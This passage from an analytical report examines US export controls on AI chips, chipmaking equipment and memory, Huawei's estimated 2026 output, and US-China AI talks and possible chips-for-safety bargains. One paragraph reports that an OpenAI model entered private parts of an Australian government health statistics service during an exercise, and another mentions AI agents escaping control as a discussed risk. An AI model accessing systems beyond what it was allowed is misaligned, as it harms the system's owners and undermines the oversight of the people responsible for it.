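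Beijing also protects the domestic market. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed them again, so looser American rules might not have won back many customers. Mueller mentions this, although it weakens his case. If Beijing would have kept Nvidia out anyway, American controls are not the only reason Huawei's market is protected.

The other half of the reply is that customers are little use to a company that can't make enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. It calculated that even then Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei did make about 800,000, so the paper's extreme assumption was about right, but its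 conclusion about computing power still holds.

Dario Amodei, who also has a commercial interest in the controls, opposes selling China chipmaking equipment as well as powerful chips, EconoTimes reported.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength about 14 times as long. The best of these, immersion machines, shine the light through a thin layer of water to print finer lines.

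China has never received an EUV machine for making chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld permission to export them since 2019. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese factories making advanced processors or memory, and barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September.

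SMIC can still make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and makes errors more likely. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a two-to-one advantage until 2030.

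The allies' rules don't match exactly. To stack chips, a factory has to etch deep holes through the silicon. Epoch AI lists the equipment for this step as controlled when it comes from Lam Research, an American company, but uncontrolled when it comes from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one. Most equipment for bonding the stacked chips is also uncontrolled. Huawei plans to use stacking to get around its lack of EUV machines, though the first Ascend chip to use stacking this way is not due until 2030.

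Some members of Congress want to close such gaps with the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict immersion DUV machines and the servicing of those already in China, which need regular repairs and spare parts. It would give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion in ASML sales at risk. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Dutch government has an interest in protecting ASML, a large national company, but Washington also needs its cooperation.

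### Controls on memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other beside the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM to China, using this measure:

memory bandwidth density = memory speed in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

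The limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An older HBM2E stack from Samsung moves about 410 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres, or about 3.7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS said every HBM stack then in production was over the limit. The rule covers South Korean memory because Samsung and SK Hynix use American chipmaking technology.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million memory stacks in the last months of 2024, before the rule took effect. It also reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC that year through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Much of Huawei's early growth therefore came from chips that were designed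 in China but used foreign-made processors and memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026.

### What Huawei, SMIC and CXMT can make

Huawei's newest chips have less computing power (TPP) than the one they replace. The Ascend figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the 910C's TPP is inferred from Epoch AI's totals.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
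| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 8,000 |

The 910C has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because the 950 depends more on SMIC, whose factories produce more defects. A common formula shows why size matters:

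share of good dies = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

SMIC doesn't publish its yield (the share of its chips that work), but if 70 per cent of its 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, it has 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre ones. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from a wafer than TSMC does, and takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC for similar chips.

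SMIC can probably make enough processor dies anyway. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced factories would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In the report's main scenario, Huawei's Ascend processors would need no more than 20,000 a month.

Memory is scarcer. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has produced small quantities of a more advanced type, HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that in late October the company planned to start full production within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by using a slower kind of memory that is easier to get in the 950PR, which makes up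 half of its expected output in 2026.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei told its customers in September that supply could not keep up with demand. This weakens the argument that the restrictions backfire, because if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out won't raise Huawei's output this year. It could still raise Huawei's prices and profits, which would help pay for more production later.

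### Huawei's 2026 output in Nvidia chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which 1,070,000 are from the 950 series and 430,000 are 910Cs. To convert them into H100s:

1. 950 series: 1,070,000 × 8,000 = 8.56 billion TPP
2. 910C: 430,000 × 12,500 = 5.38 billion TPP
3. Total: 13.94 billion TPP
4. In H100s: 13.94 billion ÷ 15,832 = about 880,000

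Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's share would be just under 4 per cent. The share would reach only 6 per cent at the high end of the uncertainty range.

Huawei's total depends heavily on foreign memory. Without the chips that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, Huawei would make 990,000 chips, equal to about 500,000 H100s. If it made two million chips in the same proportions, as the Council on Foreign Relations assumed in its high case, the total would be about 1.2 million H100s.

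TPP also doesn't measure how well the chips work in practice. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) estimated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips does the work of three to five Ascends when running models and eight to ten when training them. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would then equal 300,000 to 500,000 of those Nvidia chips for running models, but only 150,000 to 190,000 for training. The figure for running models is probably too high, because half of Huawei's chips have slow memory.

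Huawei's full-year output is about the same as the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved for China by May. If Beijing had let them all in, they would have roughly doubled the new supply. This casts doubt on whether Chinese chips could soon replace American ones, and it gives Huawei good reason to welcome Beijing's restrictions.

The gap will probably last. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China produces enough memory in 2030 for Huawei to make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, which is still less than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026.

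### Which models Chinese chips have trained

Many leading Chinese models run on Chinese chips, but few developers say they trained one there from start to finish.

The clearest case is LongCat-2.0, a language model that the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* states that the whole training run used specialised AI chips and never had to return to an earlier saved version. Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* notes that Meituan did not name the chipmaker. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think it was probably Huawei, because Meituan used more than 50,000 chips, each with less memory than an Nvidia H800, which fits Huawei's older Ascend 910B.

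LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B needed. LongCat is competent but well behind the leading models.

DeepSeek's V4 is harder to judge because DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips for it, Baptista of Reuters reported. Huawei said that V4-Flash, the smaller version, was partly trained on its chips, according to the same report. An unnamed American official alleged that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, though Reuters could not learn how the official knew. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a method for keeping chips busy while they exchange data, which DeepSeek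 tested on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the code it published for this method is for Nvidia chips.

"Training" can also mean the smaller adjustments that developers make to a finished base model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports adjusting all of V4-Flash's parameters this way on 128 Ascend 910Cs without a failed step. This shows that the chips can train a modern model reliably on a small scale, but it is little evidence about the original training.

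| Model | Chips used for training | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Chinese, for the whole run | Meituan |
| GLM-Image | Huawei, for the whole run | Z.ai |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Huawei for part; the rest undisclosed | Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Undisclosed | None from DeepSeek |
| GLM-5 | Reportedly Huawei, unconfirmed | Press reports |
| Kimi K3 | Reportedly Nvidia, abroad | Press reports |

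V4 and GLM-5 both run on Huawei chips, but the South China Morning Post reported after V4's release that China's most advanced models still relied on American chips for training.

### Software and electricity

One reason for the difference is CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Hardware problems disrupt training more than running a model, because one slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

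Huawei's chips also have software problems when running models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of the company's Ascend chips, explains that Huawei's version of the popular program vLLM is separate software that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and which features it supports varies by version.

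These problems should shrink as more developers use the chips, and this is the most convincing part of the backfire argument. Huawei can learn from DeepSeek's complaints even though it can't buy an EUV machine. It has already added hardware to the 950 that makes programming it more like programming an Nvidia chip. DeepSeek, which used to work closely with Nvidia, gave early access to V4 to Huawei but not to American chipmakers.

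Cheap electricity also makes weaker chips more practical to use. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The cuts lowered the price to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 9.1 cents for American industry. A Chinese chip that needs 50 per cent more electricity for the same work would then use 8.4 cents of power (5.6 × 1.5) for every 9.1 cents spent in the United States.

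Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, but the 910C about three times as much. At three times the energy, the electricity would cost 16.8 cents, and cheap power would not make up the difference. Cheap power also can't relieve the memory shortage.

### What the timing shows

If American controls had set off China's chip drive, investment and output should have grown faster after October 2022 than before. The table compares two-year periods, using figures from the industry association SEMI, China's statistics bureau and Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment.

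| Measure | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chipmaking equipment in China | $13.5bn to $29.6bn (up 120%) | $28.3bn to $49.6bn (up 75%) |
| Chips of all kinds made in China | 202bn to 359bn (up 78%) | 324bn to 451bn (up 39%) |
| Naura's revenue | RMB4.1bn to RMB9.7bn (up 139%) | RMB14.7bn to RMB29.8bn (up 103%) |

All three grew more slowly in percentage terms in the later period, which is evidence against the simple claim that the restrictions backfired. But fast percentage growth is easier from a small base, and equipment spending rose more in absolute terms after 2022. Some of that spending was stockpiling in anticipation of tighter rules. The chip counts mostly cover ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so they are weak evidence about AI.

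The year 2022 is also an imperfect dividing line because American restrictions began earlier. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, cut it off from TSMC in 2020 and listed SMIC that December. China's rapid growth between 2019 and 2021 may therefore have been partly a response to these restrictions. Beijing's third chip fund, set up in May 2024 and worth about RMB344 billion ($47 billion), was bigger than the second, but the second had also been bigger than the first.

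China's production of AI chips grew quickly after the controls. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and its estimated output has grown more than sevenfold in two years. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) noted that American controls correlated with faster Chinese chip production. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and demand for AI chips then soared worldwide, so Huawei would have sold more of them even without the controls.

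Private buyers' decisions may be a better sign of what the controls changed. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, and Tencent has a long-term agreement with the company. Both buyers would probably have preferred Korean memory and American chips a few years ago. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Chinese firms were moving further towards domestic chips in November, after the remote access rule and Nvidia's halt in shipments. Even this evidence is mixed, since a worldwide memory shortage gave buyers another reason to sign with CXMT.

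Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's industrial policy, because each responds to the other. Beijing steers state-funded data centres towards Chinese chips and subsidises their electricity partly because Washington has shown that it can cut off supply. Its spending before 2019 suggests that it might have done much of this anyway, but probably more slowly and with less help from companies such as ByteDance, which had little reason to give up better foreign chips.

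The balance could change later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow severalfold by 2028. As the memory shortage eases, Huawei's output will depend more on how many customers it has and how good its software is. Years of practice in a market without Nvidia would then help it much more than they do now.

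## Do the restrictions help or hinder talks on AI?

So far the restrictions have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI, but they don't seem to have won any commitment that requires Beijing to give up much. Chinese and American officials kept meeting through 2026 while Washington added new restrictions. Their agreements are mostly vague or demand little of either side, and nobody can tell whether they would have agreed on more without the restrictions.

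### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in November 2023, a month after BIS tightened its chip rules, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks mainly as a matter of national security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The foreign ministry's North America department led for China, which saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been.

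After the first meeting of the talks on AI, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese said they had protested at the meeting against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, so it is the clearest agreement on AI that they have made. It was an easy promise, because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the agreement gave neither any right to inspect the other's systems.

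The Geneva talks never had a second round. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill to the start of Trump's second term in early 2025. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

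### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home he said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

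The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, and MOFCOM described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to CCTV News. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and hackers who don't work for any government, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported.

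Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's list of outcomes includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced much the same outcomes but called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use that term, though the Chinese list still uses "artificial intelligence".

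Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover shared methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the agreement included "other safeguards" but does not list them.

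Xinhua's account of the meeting is less specific. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military decisions.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised China's misuse of AI | Protested against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
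| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same, under a different name |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI stays under human control |

China's silence on military decisions does not prove that Bessent invented the agreement. In May the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not affirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. By September, China's list of outcomes included Iran's promise not to develop one. Beijing may later confirm the military pledge too. So far only the US has reported the pledge, and the phrase "major" military actions is vague. Nine days after the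 meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

### Has the dialogue or the incident channel met?

Officials have held the dialogue once in its current form, in New York in September. The governments promised another session for November but do not appear to have announced one. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the session as planned for November. Bessent said in September that officials would meet in Shenzhen, so they may have held talks there without announcing them.

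There is no public sign that the incident channel is working yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered private parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, Washington would have had to decide how soon to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

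AI can also cause a crisis by misinforming people. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, summarised a CNN report about a near miss in spring 2026. An American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and its output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst spotted the mistake and commanders called off the boarding. Wang suspects that the story, which appeared two days before the New York talks, helped lead to the incident channel, but neither government has linked the two.

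The two governments also have to use the channels they set up. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a line for such calls. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

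### Talks and restrictions side by side

Washington has repeatedly introduced restrictions close to important meetings:

| Talks | American measure close to them | Timing of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bali, November 2022: leaders reopen climate talks | First AI chip controls | Five weeks earlier |
| San Francisco, November 2023: leaders agree to AI talks | Tighter chip controls | Four weeks earlier |
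| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars | Same day |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Memory controls and about 140 Entity List additions | 16 days later |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Guidance on chips for Chinese subsidiaries abroad | 16 days later |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Sanctions over stolen Google secrets | 24 days later |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule takes effect | Same day |

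Axios reported that Washington had also sanctioned Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries over Iran before the Beijing summit. The summit still went ahead. In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

This record is good evidence that Beijing does not treat every chip restriction as a reason to walk out of talks, but it is weaker evidence about harsher measures. Washington withheld more than 100 Entity List entries, reportedly because officials feared China's reaction, and it waited until after Shenzhen to list Megaspeed. The restrictions in the table are therefore partly those that American officials expected the relationship to survive.

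Continued talks are also weak evidence of progress, because both governments gain from being seen to talk and give up very little by attending. Stronger evidence would be a substantial concession that either government made because of the talks, such as delaying a model or letting foreigners test it. No public evidence suggests that either has made one.

### Do restrictions give Washington leverage?

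Bessent has been the most open in arguing that American strength makes the talks possible. In May he said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China was interested in guardrails. Chip controls probably add a few months to the lead, so by his argument they help the talks indirectly.

The change in China's attitude in spring 2026 offers some support for this. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model affected Beijing. Chinese officials first suspected hype, or an excuse to deny China access, but later worried that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real reason to discuss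 misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

If Lee is right, an American lead helped bring China into talks. However, the main causes were what Mythos could do and Anthropic's decision to restrict it, and BIS's rules were at most a secondary cause.

Getting China to talk is also easier than getting it to make concessions. Washington relaxed its rules on the H200 in January 2026, but Beijing let in only a small share of the approved chips, so the United States can't ask for much in return for selling them. Access to rented chips abroad would give Washington more leverage, because Tencent and Moonshot plainly want it. But the administration restricted that access just before a summit and does not appear to have offered to restore it in exchange for concessions.

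The best example of successful leverage is China's threat to the supply of rare earths in October 2025, which got the Affiliates Rule suspended. This shows that the two governments can trade one restriction for another, but not that they can trade a restriction for a safety commitment.

### Do restrictions destroy trust?

A China Daily editorial published a week before the Shenzhen meeting accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports. The Fudan University paper calls the chip dispute the most "readily verifiable test" of whether both sides are sincere in their AI talks. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks each control invites retaliation and that "escalate to de-escalate" has become a dead end.

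If this argument were right in its simplest form, China would break off talks after major restrictions. It has done so over other grievances. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which had begun eight months earlier, because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan.

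Chip controls have not led China to leave talks. China agreed to reopen the climate talks in Bali five weeks after the first chip controls, which were the greatest shock to its AI industry. Beijing seems much more willing to leave talks over Taiwan than over chips. Even the disputes over Taiwan did limited damage, since Xi endorsed the statement on nuclear weapons in Lima four months after suspending the nuclear talks.

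The calm of 2026 may owe something to a delay in arms sales to Taiwan. In September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". Approving the package could endanger the AI dialogue more than another chip rule would.

A more careful version of the argument is that China will keep attending talks but reveal less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could slow even those.

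Restrictions give Beijing a specific reason for such caution. When the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, it cited possible security flaws in the company's models. A Chinese official who told the Americans how a DeepSeek model had failed a safety test might be giving them evidence for another ban. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have recommended the talks as a way to learn about Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". That is a sensible reason for Washington to take part, but it does little to encourage China to be frank.

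This version is plausible but hard to test. Both governments would keep secrets about their most powerful models even if chips moved freely between them.

### Do the talks run on a separate track?

American officials usually say that the talks and the restrictions have little to do with each other. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in May that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" in Beijing. Trump first said that the issue had not come up, then said that it had. Wang reports that Greer also kept chip controls off the agenda in September. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

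China's behaviour partly fits this account. Its officials went to New York only 12 days after American agencies had accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. They also had reason to expect further restrictions. Before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators were predicting that the United States would tighten its controls, according to Asia Times.

Bessent and He, however, now lead both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations, whereas diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. Bessent's department also helped write the remote access rule. This overlap could be useful, since the two men can stop a dispute in one area from ruining the other. But if the trade truce collapses in January, the AI dialogue may lose the meetings where it takes place.

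Beijing also links the two subjects. When the order against DeepSeek became public in October 2026, MOFCOM demanded its withdrawal and asked Washington to use the AI dialogue. In November it combined its threat over the remote access rule with another request for talks. These requests count against the separate-track argument, because MOFCOM wants to discuss restrictions in the dialogue. They also count against the claim that restrictions have destroyed trust, since a government that had given up on the talks would have little reason to ask for more. But Beijing risks little by asking, and doing so makes Washington look like the unreasonable side.

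The separate-track argument fits the record best, as long as "separate" refers only to the agenda. The restrictions have probably done little to stop meetings, but they may well have made them less frank. A large enough dispute over trade or Taiwan could still end the talks.

### Could Washington trade chips for safety commitments?

Some people want to go beyond talking and trade access to technology for promises about safety. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a version of this in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build weapons with it.

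Triolo thinks Washington should consider a different kind of offer, bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI so that it could protect its critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. If Lee is right about what worries Beijing, China might value this more than H200s. American officials would object that China could use the same tools to find weaknesses in other people's networks as well as its own.

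The Fudan paper does not expect a single grand bargain. It thinks gradual, technical talks on particular chip issues are more likely.

Any exchange would need a way to check that China was keeping its side:

| Possible Chinese commitment | How Americans could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Compare reports with incidents seen from outside | China could hide an incident inside its own networks |
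| Test models before release | Have independent testers repeat the tests | A developer could test one version and release another |
| Withhold dangerous open-weight models | Look for published weights | A developer could still pass a model on privately |
| Limit the size of training runs | Inspect chips and training records | Inspectors must know where all the chips are |
| Keep humans in charge of major military operations | Hardly any way from outside | An army can change its software in minutes |

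Limits on training are the best-studied case. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to verify them in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the record matched the snapshots.

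Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 10 per cent, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 30 chips chosen at random, the chance that they miss the run is:

0.9³⁰ = 0.04, or 4 per cent

They would therefore have about a 96 per cent chance of catching it, provided that the snapshots were genuine.

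The method fails if the chips are in a building inspectors don't know about. Inspectors would need a nearly complete count of China's smuggled and domestically made chips, which they could get only with Beijing's help.

Beijing also distrusts monitoring hardware, as its suspicions of a backdoor in the H20 showed. According to the Fudan paper, the requirement to test H200s in the United States before export raised similar fears of tampering. A chip that reports on its user to American inspectors would be much harder for Beijing to accept.

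### Who could take back what?

A bargain is risky for whichever side gives up something it can't recover. Suppose Washington let China buy 200,000 H200s in return for a promise to test new models before release. A year later China stops the testing. BIS could refuse further licences, but the chips would keep working:

200,000 × 15,800 = about 3.2 billion TPP

That is more than 260 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Atoms for Peace had the same problem. For its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with heavy water from the United States.

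Rented chips would be safer for Washington. BIS could license a data centre in Norway to rent H200s to a Chinese developer on condition that the developer had its models tested. If the testing stopped, BIS could withdraw the licence and the operator could cut off access the same day. BIS already reviews applications for such rentals case by case, so it would not have to change the rule. The developer would keep any model it had finished but could not train another there. Neither government appears to have proposed this in public.

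Chinese officials, for their part, have good reason to doubt that an American licence would last, given Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025. Rented chips are even easier to take away than purchased ones. The Fudan paper also predicts that Beijing will reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Beijing considers the restrictions illegitimate, so it would object to making concessions to have them removed.

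American politics would also make a bargain difficult. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and pull ahead. The AI Overwatch Act, if Congress passes it, would keep Trump from offering Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

The exchange of October 2025 avoided most of these problems. Each government suspended a published rule. The other could see the suspension immediately, and either could restore its rule within days. A first exchange involving AI safety would probably also have to be small, visible and easy to cancel. For instance, China could let outside experts test one model before release, and the United States could license one large rental for a limited time.

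### The G20 meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In the summer, American officials were already treating the summit as a backdrop for that meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). By early December, the two governments had apparently not announced an agenda on AI or a date for the missing November session.

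Trade is likely to come first. Reuters expects the leaders to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the truce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust. But Miami is the last planned meeting between the leaders before 17 February, when data centres with large Chinese customers will need licences. If either government wants to exchange access to rented computing power for a safety commitment, the meeting would be a natural time to raise it.
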